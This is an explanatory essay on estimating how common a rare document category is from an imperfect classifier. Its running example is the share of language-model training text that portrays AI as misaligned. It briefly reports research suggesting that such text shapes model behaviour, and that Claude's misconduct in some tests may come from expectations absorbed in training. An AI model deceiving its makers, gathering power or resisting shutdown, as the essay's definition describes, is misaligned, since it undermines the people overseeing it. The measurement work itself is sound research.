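# Estimating How Common a Rare Kind of Document Is from an Imperfect Classifier

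## What a prevalence figure states, and the four numbers behind it

Prevalence estimation means working out what share of a large collection belongs to some category, usually without a person examining every item. Epidemiologists do it for diseases and ecologists for species. Machine-learning researchers, who call it quantification, do it with trained models, for instance to estimate what share of blog posts support a candidate.

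AI safety researchers now face a version of the same problem. Developers train a language model on a corpus, a very large body of text mostly from the web, and some of that text portrays AI systems as misaligned, meaning that they deceive their makers, gather power or resist shutdown. Researchers want to know what share of the corpus portrays AI this way. Nobody can read hundreds of billions of words, so they run a classifier, a program that decides whether each document belongs to the category, and estimate the share from the documents it flags.

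The share matters because such text seems to affect how models behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on different mixes of text, then tested them with simple two-option questions. The models picked the misaligned option 45% of the time after ordinary training text, 31% after a filter had removed most discussion of AI, and 51% with synthetic documents about misaligned AI added. The rise to 51% did not reappear on a second set of questions that the added documents did not cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops Claude, suspect that Claude's misconduct in some tests came from expectations about AI absorbed in training, most likely from science fiction. They lowered the rate of misconduct by training on stories about AI that behaves well.

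### Population, unit and definition

Prevalence, written θ, is the true share of a stated population that belongs to a category. A corpus passes through several stages before a model trains on it, and θ can differ at each one. Suppose a crawl has one million documents, 1,000 of which portray AI as misaligned, so θ is 0.1%. A quality filter then removes 600,000 documents, mostly spam and duplicates, but only 200 of the 1,000, because stories and essays survive such filters better than spam does. The filtered corpus has 400,000 documents, 800 of them in the category, so θ has doubled to 0.2% without anyone adding text about AI.

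Real corpora show the same dependence. Tice and colleagues ran one keyword filter over the text for two stages of training, and it flagged 9.30% of the first stage's text and 7.88% of the second's. Prevalence also varies with time and place. *Learning to Quantify* (Esuli, Fabris and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 2001 news archive, where the share of stories about terrorism differs before and after 11 September. A figure for "the web" therefore means little unless its author specifies the crawl, filters, languages and years.

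The unit also matters, because documents vary greatly in length and models train on tokens, the words and word fragments that software splits text into. Suppose a corpus has ten stories about rogue AI of 5,000 tokens each and 990 other pages of 500 tokens each. The stories make up 1% of the 1,000 documents but 9.2% of the tokens (50,000 of 545,000). If the stories were replaced with ten forum comments of 50 tokens each, the document share would still be 1%, but the token share would drop to about 0.1%. For a rare category, the token share is roughly the document share multiplied by the ratio of the average length of documents in the category to that of other documents.

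The best unit depends on the comparison. Tice and colleagues measured their added text in tokens, about 1% of the total, so comparing the natural share with theirs requires measuring it in tokens too. Researchers can still estimate the token share with a classifier that judges whole documents if they weight each document by its length. They then have to weight the classifier's errors the same way, because a classifier that misses mainly long stories misses a larger share of the tokens than of the documents.

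The last of the three, the definition of the category, is probably the hardest to settle. It was fairly easy for Esuli, Moreo and Sebastiani (2021), who set up a competition in estimating prevalence from text in *LeQua@CLEF2022*. They took a large crawl of Amazon product reviews and dropped every review that was shorter than 200 characters or that no user had found useful. They classed reviews with four or five stars as positive and those with one or two as negative. Even here the definition affected the denominator, because three-star reviews fell into neither class and were not counted.

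Web pages have no existing ratings for how they portray AI, so a researcher has to decide what counts as portraying it as misaligned. Misaligned AI is discussed in films, novels and technical papers on models that cheat their reward signal. A paper that warns about deceptive models might count as "portraying AI as misaligned" or as merely discussing the possibility. A long novel with one relevant chapter is also hard to classify, as is a story in which a machine contemplates betrayal and decides against it. Many of the documents that Tice and colleagues wrote to *improve* their models' behaviour have this second form. The prevalence under a broad definition could be several times the prevalence under a narrow one, and each figure would be correct for its own definition.

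### Four counts and four rates

Once the population, unit and definition are fixed, every document either belongs to the category or does not, and the classifier either flags it or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. True positives are members of the category that the classifier flags, and false negatives are members that it misses. False positives, or false alarms, are non-members that it flags, and true negatives are non-members that it does not flag. The table of these four counts is called the confusion matrix.

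Consider a constructed example. An imaginary corpus contains 100 million documents, of which 0.1%, or 100,000, portray AI as misaligned. An imaginary classifier flags 90% of those members and 0.5% of everything else. Multiplication gives the expected counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the category | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Non-members | 499,500 | 99,400,500 | 99,900,000 |
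| Total | 589,500 | 99,410,500 | 100,000,000 |

Real researchers would see only the bottom row, because the split between members and non-members is exactly what they do not know. Four rates summarise the inside of the table:

- Sensitivity, or recall (Se), is the share of true members that the classifier flags: 90,000 / 100,000 = 90%.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the classifier flags: 499,500 / 99,900,000 = 0.5%.
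- Specificity is 1 minus the false-positive rate, here 99.5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged documents that truly belong to the category: 90,000 / 589,500 = 15.3%.

Each of the first three rates has a single class as its denominator. Sensitivity concerns members only, while the false-positive rate and specificity concern non-members only, so none of the three changes when members become rarer or more common, provided that the documents within each class stay of the same kind. Precision mixes the classes. Its denominator contains true positives, whose number rises and falls with θ, and false alarms, which come from the non-members and hardly change in number as long as the category is rare. In symbols:

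precision = θ·Se / (θ·Se + (1 − θ)·FPR)

The invented classifier's precision falls as prevalence falls, even though the classifier itself doesn't change. Its precision is 99.4% on a test set in which half the documents are members, 95.2% at a prevalence of 10%, 64.5% at 1%, and 15.3% at the constructed corpus's prevalence of 0.1%.

This matters in practice because labelled collections for rare categories seldom have the natural proportions. Esuli and colleagues explain in their textbook that a training set for a one-in-a-million disease usually includes every available positive example and leaves out many of the negative ones, since a set with one positive among a million would teach the classifier almost nothing. Precision measured on such a collection is specific to that collection. A developer who applies the "99% precision" in a classifier's documentation to a web corpus could be wrong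 about most of the flagged documents.

Overall accuracy, the share of all documents the classifier gets right, is even less informative here. The invented classifier scores 99.5%, but a program that never flags anything would score 99.9%.

### Right about documents, right about totals

With a precision of 15.3%, the classifier is a poor tool for a developer who plans to delete whatever it flags, because more than five in six of the deleted documents would have nothing to do with misaligned AI. The developer needs a correct answer for each document, which is called classification. A researcher who wants only the share of such documents needs a correct total, which is called quantification.

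Esuli and colleagues illustrate the difference with two surveys. A telephone company reads its customers' comments to find those who may leave for a competitor, and it needs to identify each one because it plans to call them with a better offer. A fast-food company that asks people what they think of onions in cheeseburgers only needs to know how many respondents like them.

Classifying documents well requires few false alarms and misses in all, but estimating the number of members requires only that the numbers of false alarms and misses be close. The best classifier for one aim may therefore not be the best for the other. A common score for classifiers is F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Suppose one classifier makes 10 false alarms and 10 misses on a test set, and another makes 8 false alarms and 10 misses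 on the same set. The second has the higher F1 because it makes fewer errors. But the first flags exactly as many documents as there are members, because its false alarms offset its misses, while the second flags two too few.

Errors can cancel on a much larger scale. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy case with 1,500 items, of which 1,000 are members. The classifier flags 830 members and misses 170, but it also flags 170 of the 500 non-members. It therefore flags exactly 1,000 items, which matches the true number of members, even though it is wrong about 340 items and its accuracy is only 77%.

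That result depends on the mix of items. The toy classifier has a sensitivity of 83% and a false-positive rate of 34%. Give it another 1,500 items of the same two kinds, of which only 300 are members, and on average it catches 249 of them and raises 408 false alarms. It now flags 657 items, more than twice the true number, although its behaviour on each class has not changed at all. Misses and false alarms cancel only when

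θ·(1 − Se) = (1 − θ)·FPR, that is, when θ = FPR / (FPR + 1 − Se).

For the toy classifier, this balance point is two-thirds, the prevalence in the original sample. The count is too low when prevalence is above that point and too high when it is below, and the error is proportional to the distance from it. Dos Reis and colleagues showed the same pattern on real data, with a classifier that uses flight records to distinguish two species of mosquito.

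Most classifiers give each document a score and flag those above a threshold, so moving the threshold trades misses against false alarms. The threshold at which the two kinds of error balance depends on θ, as dos Reis and colleagues note, so a researcher would have to know θ, the quantity being estimated, to choose it.

The errors also don't always lean the same way. Many learning methods trained on lopsided data favour the larger class and so undercount the smaller one. Esuli and colleagues cite an experiment on 5,148 test sets, averaging more than 15,000 examples each, in which a linear support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) averaged 0.109 misses per false alarm for the majority class. A miss for one class is a false alarm for the other, so this works out to roughly nine misses per false alarm for the minority class.

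The classifier in the constructed example errs in the other direction. Its false alarms and misses would be equal at a prevalence of about 4.8%, but the prevalence in the imaginary corpus is only 0.1%, so the classifier makes 499,500 false alarms and 10,000 misses, about fifty to one.

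## Why raw counts mislead when the category is rare

The constructed classifier flags 589,500 of the 100 million documents in the imaginary corpus. Dividing the first number by the second gives an estimate that 0.59% of the corpus portrays AI as misaligned, nearly six times the true share of 0.1%. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, calls this method classify and count.

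### The raw rate and its floor

Flagged documents come from two groups. Members of the category make up a share θ of the corpus, and the classifier flags a fraction Se of them, so they contribute Se·θ. Non-members make up the other 1 − θ, and the classifier flags a fraction FPR of them, which contributes FPR·(1 − θ). The raw positive rate p, the share of the corpus that the classifier flags, is the sum:

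p = Se·θ + FPR·(1 − θ)

For the example this gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999 = 0.005895, or 0.59%. Epidemiologists use the same equation for the share of people who test positive for a disease, which they call the apparent prevalence. Collecting the terms in θ gives a more useful form:

p = FPR + (Se − FPR)·θ

The raw rate is therefore a straight line in θ that starts at FPR. If the corpus contained no documents about misaligned AI, θ would be zero and the classifier would still flag 0.5% of the corpus, or 500,000 documents. This is the false-positive floor. The slope, Se − FPR, is 0.895, so replacing 1,000 non-members with members adds 895 flagged documents. The 100,000 members in the example add 89,500 to the floor of 500,000, so about 85% of the raw count would be there even if the category were empty.

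The next table applies the same classifier to corpora with different prevalences.

| True prevalence θ | Raw positive rate p | p divided by θ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.45% | 0.95 | 95% |
| 1% | 1.40% | 1.4 | 65% |
| 0.1% | 0.59% | 5.9 | 15% |
| 0.01% | 0.51% | 51 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.50% | – | 0% |

Prevalence falls a thousandfold from the first row to the fourth, but the raw rate falls less than nineteenfold, and nearly all of that drop happens while the category is still fairly common. A researcher who sees a raw rate of 0.51% could have a corpus with one relevant document in 10,000, or one with none.

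### Why precision collapses

The fall in the last column of the table is easiest to follow in odds. Among flagged documents, the ratio of true members to false alarms is

[θ / (1 − θ)] × [Se / FPR]

The first factor is the odds that a random document belongs to the category. The second depends only on the classifier and here equals 0.9 / 0.005 = 180, so a flag multiplies the odds of membership by 180 in any corpus. In a balanced test set, the odds rise from 1:1 to 180:1, which gives the 99% precision. In the imaginary corpus, they rise from 1:999 to only 180:999, which gives a precision of 15%. When fewer than one document in 181 (about 0.55%) is a member, most of this classifier's flags are wrong.

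Using a large language model as the classifier does not avoid this problem. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski imagines using such models to check each day's news for an event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of having happened. If the models err 1% of the time, both when the event is in the reports and when it isn't, ten out of eleven alerts will be false. The 1% is illustrative, because it comes from a leaderboard that measures how often models invent things when they summarise short documents, not how well they detect events. But a classifier with a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 1% of documents even if none belonged to the category, and that is ten times the prevalence in the constructed example.

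### Which way the count errs

Subtracting θ from the raw rate gives the error of classify and count:

p − θ = FPR − (FPR + 1 − Se)·θ

The error is zero at the balance point, or break-even prevalence, which is about 4.8% for the constructed classifier. Above that point the raw rate is too low, as in the first row of the table, where it is 9.45% for a true 10%. Below it the raw rate is too high, as in the other rows. The overstatement can never exceed the FPR, which is half a percentage point here. An error of that size would hardly matter for a category that made up 3% of the corpus, but it is five times the size of a category that makes up 0.1%.

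The same equation also gives the false-positive rate at which a count is correct for a given prevalence. A guide to a software package from the Bristol Vaccine Centre gives the example of a disease that 10% of people have and a test that detects 80% of cases. The errors cancel if the test's specificity is about 97.8%, which is a false-positive rate of about 2.2%. With a specificity of 95%, a sample of 1,000 people yields 125 positive results on average, though only 100 people are ill. With a specificity of 99.5%, it yields about 85, because there are too few false positives to offset the missed cases.

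At a prevalence of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, false positives and missed documents cancel out only if the classifier wrongly flags about one non-member in 10,000, one-fiftieth of the constructed classifier's rate. The raw rate stays within a tenth of the true prevalence as long as the false-positive rate is no higher than about two in 10,000. Some classifiers may be that accurate, but showing that a particular one is requires a very large number of labelled documents.

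### More data does not help

Web-scale corpora are so large that chance errors almost vanish, which can make a raw rate look more trustworthy than it is. *On the accuracy of estimators based on a binary classifier* (Scholtus and van Delden, 2020) separates two kinds of error in official statistics. Noise is the variation caused by the classifier's random mistakes, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of documents. Bias is the systematic error, p − θ, which does not depend on the number of documents.

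Their formula for the standard error, applied to the constructed example, gives

√[(Se(1 − Se)·θ + FPR(1 − FPR)·(1 − θ)) / N] ≈ 0.0007 percentage points

The noise is about 700 documents in 100 million, whereas the bias is 489,500. An analyst who reported only the noise would put a very narrow interval around a number nearly six times the true count. The formula assumes that the classifier errs independently on each document. Web pages often have near-identical copies, and a classifier tends to make the same mistake on each copy, so the real noise would be larger and the bias would be the same.

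Training the classifier on more examples doesn't necessarily help. Forman tested classify and count on 21 text-classification tasks, varying the percentage of positives in the training and test sets independently. A method that corrects the raw count for the classifier's error rates approached the right answer as the number of positive training examples grew, but classify and count did not, because each trained classifier was in effect tuned to one percentage of positives. Giving the training set the same mix as the test set did not fix this. When 20% of the test documents were positive, classify and count was most accurate with about 30% positives in training. Forman advises using it only where an extremely accurate classifier is available, as when separating German news articles from English ones.

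His test sets ranged from 5% to 95% positive, well above the prevalences at issue here, and he notes that rare categories would need a much larger benchmark. The case against raw counts at 0.1% therefore rests more on the arithmetic than on his experiments. Among statisticians, Kloos, Meertens and colleagues observe more generally that adding up an accurate algorithm's predictions often still gives a biased total.

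### Comparisons between corpora

Even if raw counts give the wrong share, they might still be useful for comparisons, such as whether one corpus has more text about misaligned AI than another or whether the share is rising from year to year. The classifier's errors may cancel if they are the same in both corpora or both years.

False positives distort the ratio between two corpora's raw rates much more than the difference. Suppose a second imaginary corpus has a prevalence of 0.3%, three times the first. The classifier flags 0.77% of the second corpus and 0.59% of the first, so the raw rates are only 1.3 times apart. False positives add about 0.5 percentage points to both rates, which pulls their ratio towards 1 but mostly cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. The raw rates differ by 0.179 percentage points and the true ones by 0.2, so the raw difference is too small by about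 a tenth. In Scholtus and van Delden's general formula, the estimated difference equals the true difference multiplied by Se − FPR.

This compression could hide real changes. A quality filter that doubles the prevalence from 0.1% to 0.2% would move the raw rate only from 0.59% to 0.68%. Growth over time can also look smaller than it is. Scholtus and van Delden use the example of a program that picks out police reports about cybercrime, which in reality caught 133 of 168 known cases. In their hypothetical, it flags 100,000 of a million reports one year and 150,000 of a million the next, an apparent growth of 50%. Suppose also that the program wrongly flags 5% of reports about other crimes. Subtracting 5 percentage points from each year's raw rate leaves 5% in the first year and 10% in the second, so the true number of cybercrimes has doubled. This holds whatever the program's sensitivity is,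 as long as it stays the same.

All of this assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on both corpora. Scholtus and van Delden warn that this assumption may fail if the classifier has been updated or the material has changed substantially. When the category is rare, even small changes in the error rates can make the comparison misleading. Suppose the second corpus also has a prevalence of 0.1%, but contains more technical writing about machine learning, on which the classifier has a higher false-positive rate, raising the overall false-positive rate from 0.5% to 0.7%. The classifier then flags 0.79% of the second corpus, slightly more than it flagged in the corpus where the category was three times as common.

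### The 9.30% figure

The most prominent published number of this kind comes from Tice and colleagues, whose keyword blocklist flagged 9.30% of main-stage training text for removal. They filtered the text partly to measure how discussion of AI affects a model and partly to have a clean base for adding their own documents. They replaced the flagged text by drawing again from the remaining documents.

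The figure appears to be a share of tokens. The filter kept 453.5 billion of 500 billion tokens and removed 46.5 billion, which is exactly 9.30%. For the later, smaller training stage, the same calculation gives 6.8%, but the published figure is 7.88%, so that figure may count something else, perhaps documents.

Tice and colleagues built the list by hand, adding terms that often appear in discussions of misaligned AI, such as "Superintelligence" and "The Terminator". To check it, they labelled 529 documents. Most came from three places: pages from their own web corpus that contained science-fiction terms, articles from LessWrong (a forum where AI risk is a frequent subject), and a collection of AI safety literature called StampyAI. Some documents were unrelated to AI, some discussed it neutrally, a few described it behaving well, and 230 were labelled as misalignment, a broad group that included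 stories of any intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. They wanted a list that caught all 230 while removing less than 10% of the training data.

The finished list has 685 terms in nine categories:

| Category | Terms | Examples | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Flags alone |
| Fictional agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | Flags alone |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Flags alone |
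| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, DeepMind | Flags alone |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot | Flags with a term from the rows below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, deceives | Flags with an entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | Flags with an entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Flags with an entity |
| Extinction-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Flags with an entity |

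The rules account for much of the 9.30%. A single mention of OpenAI is enough to remove a business story. Most of the flagged documents matched a rule that requires only an entity and a negative word somewhere in the same document, so a long article that mentions a robot on its first page and a dangerous road on its tenth would be flagged. "Transformers", "Machine Learning" and "Neural Networks" were among the most frequent triggers, and "Transformers" presumably brought in some pages about electrical equipment. The researchers report that the list caught mainly technical documents, articles and essays on science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government matters.

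The researchers print three flagged documents, all from the later training stage. One is a news report about a public session at Carnegie Mellon University on the ethics of AI in the US Department of Defense, which opens with a robot that searches for land mines. Another is a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course, followed by a guest's remark that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. The third is the opening of an essay on kinds of AI that ethical developers should avoid. None of the printed passages describes an AI system that deceives its makers, gathers power or resists shutdown. The podcast might count under the researchers' broad labeling definition, though the guest is talking about another human-like species, not machines. These three are probably better matches than most flagged documents, because a language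 model, GPT-5.1, had also picked them out in a separate analysis.

The 9.30% figure is a raw positive rate for a target much wider than misaligned AI. Tice and colleagues set a goal for recall but report neither precision nor a false-positive rate. They could have counted how many of the 299 labelled documents outside the misalignment group the list flags, but the labelled set was gathered largely by searching for science fiction and AI safety, so that count would be a poor guide to how often the list wrongly flags ordinary web pages.

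Prevalences that differ by a factor of ten can produce the same raw rate of 9.30%. If the list catches every member of the category, the formula for p gives a prevalence of 0.1% when the false-positive rate is 9.21% and 1% when it is 8.38%. The raw rate alone gives only an upper bound on prevalence. With perfect recall, the bound is 9.30%, because true members cannot outnumber flagged documents. With 80% recall, it rises to 11.6%.

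The result also depended on the limit the researchers set. They accepted any list that removed less than 10% of the data, and the one they kept removed 9.30%. With a 20% limit, they might have added more terms and published a higher number for the same corpus.

### What 230 out of 230 shows

The upper bound depends on recall, and the evidence for recall is that the researchers aimed to catch all 230 labelled documents. Even if the finished list does catch them all, that would be weak evidence of its recall on the web, because the researchers used the same documents to build the list and could add a term whenever a draft missed one. A list made up of one distinctive phrase from each of the 230 would also score 100%, and might catch almost nothing else.

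The way they found the documents makes this worse. They chose the web pages in the set from pages that contained science-fiction terms, so the set can't show how the list performs on pages without them. The other two sources are full of the specialist vocabulary of AI safety, so a document from either is likely to contain a term like "existential risk" or the name of a well-known organisation. The set lacks the kind of document the list is most likely to miss, such as a short story in which a household machine, known only by a woman's name, locks its owner out and lies about it. Nobody knows how common such stories are. Even if the 230 had been a fresh random sample of the web's misaligned-AI documents, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true recall of a little under 99%.

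Tice and colleagues write that they preferred recall to precision so they could be confident that most AI-related content was gone. This was reasonable for their purpose, which was to find out whether discussion of AI affects a model's behaviour. The filtered model scored about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general ability, averaging 0.48 against 0.49. They note that a filter of this kind is probably unsuitable for production training runs, and suggest multi-stage filters and fine-tuned language models for anyone who needs better precision.

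The difference between a raw rate and a prevalence does affect how to read their other results, though. They added about 5 billion tokens of invented stories and articles about misaligned AI to the 500 billion tokens of the main stage. If such text already made up 9.30% of the original tokens, the addition raised its share by only about a tenth, to 10.2%. If the original share was 0.1%, the addition multiplied it about elevenfold. The published figures are not enough to determine which share is closer to the truth.

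### Other published shares

A brief search turned up no other published share of AI-related or misaligned-AI text in a training corpus, with or without error rates. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) comes closest, with labels for 14.9 million documents from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text. Monson's team split the documents into 95 million chunks and labeled them from a library of 16,790 concepts, covering subject, tone, purpose and the people or places named. The post gives shares for a few common labels (such as the 83.58% of chunks labeled "matter-of-fact") but none for AI.

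Anyone could compute such a share from the released labels, but it would again be a raw positive rate. Monson's team checks quality by having a language model score the labels from 1 to 5, counting 2 or higher as a success. The model scores only labels that were already assigned, so the check can help estimate precision but not how many chunks are missing a label they should have. The post also mentions that thousands of the concepts each appear in only a small fraction of chunks. For those concepts, even a very low false-positive rate could account for much of the count.

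## Audit sampling: measuring precision and recall by labelling documents

Of the constructed classifier's 589,500 flags, 499,500 are false alarms. A researcher can't tell this from the flags alone, but can find out with an audit sample of a few thousand documents. The documents are picked at random by a known rule, and people read and label each one carefully. A sample of flagged documents gives an estimate of the classifier's precision. A sample of unflagged documents gives some idea of how many members the classifier missed, which the researcher needs to calculate recall.

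Lawyers face the same problem in civil lawsuits, where one side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, worked out how to evaluate such searches from samples, and much of that work also applies to training corpora.

### Why precision is cheap and recall is expensive

In the constructed example, 15.3% of flagged documents are members, so a labeller has to read about 655 of them to find 100 members. About one in 9,900 unflagged documents is a member (10,000 of 99.4 million), so finding 100 members there would take nearly a million labels.

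Suppose labellers read 1,000 random flagged documents and find 153 members, which is the expected result. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 13.1% to 17.7%. The method that produces such an interval captures the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. Multiplying both ends by the 589,500 flags gives an estimate of 77,000 to 104,000 members caught, and the true number is 90,000. This estimate needs no correction for the false-positive floor because the labellers recognise false alarms and don't count them.

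Labellers then read 3,000 random unflagged documents. A sample of that size contains 0.3 members on average, so about three times in four it contains none. Even then, the classifier may have missed some. If a share r of the unflagged documents were members, the chance of drawing none in n documents would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So after zero finds in n documents, the 95% upper limit on the share is roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. Here the limit is 0.1%, or about 99,000 of the 99.4 million unflagged documents.

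The corpus could therefore contain between 77,000 and 203,000 members, a prevalence of about 0.08% to 0.2%. Recall could be anywhere from 44% to 100%. Each of the two intervals can fail to contain its true value 5% of the time, so the combined range is correct in at least 90% of audits.

Labelling more documents narrows the range slowly. The next table assumes that the labellers keep finding no members among the unflagged documents. Its last column gives the chance of finding none if the classifier missed 10,000 members.

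| Unflagged documents read | Most members missed | Highest prevalence | Lowest recall | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 99,000 | 0.20% | 44% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.13% | 72% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 0.11% | 89% | 5% |

With ten times as many labels, 30,000, the labellers would probably find about three members. If they found three, the estimated number missed would be between 2,000 and 29,000, so recall would still be quite uncertain, at between about 73% and 98%.

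### Best estimates of recall

Researchers often publish only a best estimate of recall, which is the estimated number of members caught divided by the estimated number caught plus missed. In the audit of 3,000 unflagged documents, each member found represents about 33,000 missed ones. The best estimate is 100% if the labellers find none, 73% if they find one, and 58% if they find two, so it cannot equal the true recall of 90%.

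Webber gives an example where the estimate is also wrong on average. A search returns 2,000 documents, half of them relevant, and leaves out 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant. True recall is 25%. If assessors label 100 documents from each part, the average estimate over many repeated samples is 31%. The average is too high because a sample with few of the missed relevant documents raises the estimate by much more than a sample with many of them lowers it.

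Webber also points out that people who evaluate their own search and report only a best estimate have an incentive to use a small sample, since it is less likely to turn up a missed document. Reporting an interval removes this incentive, because a small sample gives a wide interval.

### Intervals for a small proportion

Most statistics textbooks teach an interval based on the normal distribution, also known as the Wald interval. If x of n sampled documents are members, p̂ = x/n, and the interval is

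p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n]

The formula works reasonably well for the 153 finds in 1,000. With zero finds, p̂ is zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies certainty that the classifier missed nothing. In the constructed example, about 74% of samples of 3,000 unflagged documents contain no members, so this "95%" interval would contain the true value only about 26% of the time.

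The textbook interval can also fail when the labellers do find something. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often it contains a true proportion of 0.5%. The figure is 94.5% for a sample of 591 but only 79.2% for a sample of 592. Coverage drops because about 15% of samples this size contain exactly one member, and the interval from such a sample just reaches 0.5% at n = 591 but stops just short at n = 592. Brown and colleagues also reviewed the usual textbook advice on when the interval is safe, such as having at least five expected finds, and concluded that it can't be trusted.

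The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called exact, avoids the normal approximation. Its upper end is the proportion at which the probability of finding x or fewer members would be 2.5%, and its lower end is the proportion at which the probability of finding x or more would be 2.5%. With zero finds, the upper end solves (1 − r)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives about 3.7/n. The rule of three gives the smaller 3/n because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side. Both are legitimate, but authors should state which they used. In the constructed audit, the upper limit on missed documents is 99,000 with the rule of three and 122,000 with Clopper–Pearson.

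The exact interval's true coverage is never below 95% and is often well above it. Webber calculated that its average coverage for samples of 20 is 97.7%, compared with 85.1% for the textbook interval.

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but applies it differently. The textbook method calculates the spread from the observed proportion. Wilson's method goes through the candidate values for the true proportion, calculates the spread each one would produce, and keeps those within 1.96 standard errors of the observed result. The ends of the interval are

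[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With zero finds, the lower end is 0 and the upper end is z²/(n + z²), or about 3.8/n. Its average coverage in Webber's calculations is 95.3%. The three methods give these results for the constructed audit:

| Method | 153 members in 1,000 flagged documents | No members in 3,000 unflagged documents |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook normal | 13.1% to 17.5% | 0% to 0% |
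| Wilson | 13.2% to 17.7% | 0% to 0.128% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 13.1% to 17.7% | 0% to 0.123% |

Any of the three would do for precision. For the missed documents, only the last two make sense.

For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues recommend the simpler method of adding two imaginary finds and two imaginary non-finds, then using the textbook formula. This is risky for very rare categories. In the constructed audit, two imaginary finds in 3,000 raise the upper limit to about 158,000 missed documents. Webber tested the same adjustment on recall in simulated lawsuits where relevant documents were scarce. The adjustment reduced how often the nominal 95% intervals contained the true recall from 86% to 83%, because the imaginary finds made the number of missed documents look too large.

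Recall needs its own interval because it combines two uncertain numbers. Webber's recommended method starts with a probability distribution for the number of members in each of the two parts of the corpus, given what the labellers found there. A computer draws 40,000 pairs of numbers from these distributions, calculates recall for each pair, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In Webber's simulated lawsuits, this range contained the true recall 95% of the time. For one real search, a textbook interval ran from 49% to 107%, although the search had missed known relevant documents and so its recall was below 100%. Webber's method gave 45% to 93%.

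For the constructed audit, Webber's method gives a recall between about 52% and just under 100%. Because the labellers found no missed documents, the lower end depends partly on which proportions each distribution assumes are plausible before any labelling. Webber's preferred assumption favours proportions near 0% and 100%. Treating all proportions as equally plausible would lower the bottom of the range to about 42%.

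### Recall on positives that someone went looking for

Random sampling rarely finds the documents a classifier misses, so researchers often test recall on members of the class that they found by searching, as Tice and colleagues did with their 230 documents. Such tests usually overstate recall, because documents that are easy to find also tend to be easy for the classifier to recognise.

Suppose that 60,000 of the 100,000 members in the imaginary corpus use familiar terms such as "rogue AI" or "Skynet", and the classifier catches 99% of them. The other 40,000 tell their stories in ordinary words, and it catches 76.5% of those. It catches 90,000 members in total, so its overall recall is 90%. On a test set built by searching for the familiar terms, its measured recall would be about 99%. A researcher who applied that figure to the 90,000 caught members would estimate that the classifier had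 missed about 900, when it had missed 10,000.

The same bias appears when researchers build the test set from documents that an earlier version of the classifier flagged, because documents the earlier version missed never enter the set. Collecting a larger test set in the same way narrows the interval around the estimate but doesn't remove the bias.

A random sample of near misses, documents that scored just below the classifier's threshold, is more informative. Suppose one million unflagged documents fall in this band, and 6,000 of the 10,000 missed members are among them. About one document in 167 in the band is then a member, so labelling 3,000 of them at random would turn up about 18 members. From that result, we would estimate that the band contains between about 3,600 and 9,500 missed members. Since the classifier missed at least 3,600 members and caught at most 104,000, its recall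 can't be above about 97%.

Near misses also show what kinds of documents the classifier gets wrong, which helps researchers improve both the classifier and the labelling instructions. Researchers can use near misses to disprove a claim of very high recall but not to establish one, because near misses come from a small part of the corpus. The other 98.4 million unflagged documents could still include many members that the classifier scored as clearly irrelevant. Researchers need to sample those documents too, and can do so more efficiently by giving documents that are more likely to be members a higher, known chance of selection.

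### When the labeller wrongly accepts documents

So far we have assumed that labellers make no mistakes. Real labellers, like classifiers, have a false-positive rate and a sensitivity, and even a very low false-positive rate causes large errors in estimates from the unflagged documents.

A labeller who recognises every true member but wrongly accepts one non-member in 1,000 would have little effect on the count among the flagged documents, adding about 500 false members to 90,000 real ones. Among the unflagged documents, the same error rate would add about 99,400 false members to 10,000 real ones. In the sample of 3,000 unflagged documents, the labeller would report 3.3 members on average, three of them false. The estimated prevalence would be 0.2%, double the true value, and the estimated recall would be about 45% instead of 90%.

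Reading more documents wouldn't help, because the number of non-members the labeller wrongly accepts grows in proportion to the sample. To keep these errors below a tenth of the missed members, the labeller would have to accept fewer than one non-member in 100,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating such accuracy would require the labeller to judge 300,000 known non-members without a mistake.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, estimate each day what share of views on Pinterest, an image-sharing site, goes to content that breaks the site's rules. They do this by having a large language model label a random sample. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, if the labeller had a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the items it labelled positive would be false positives.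 Pinterest's rule experts find that the false positives are usually borderline material rather than harmless posts.

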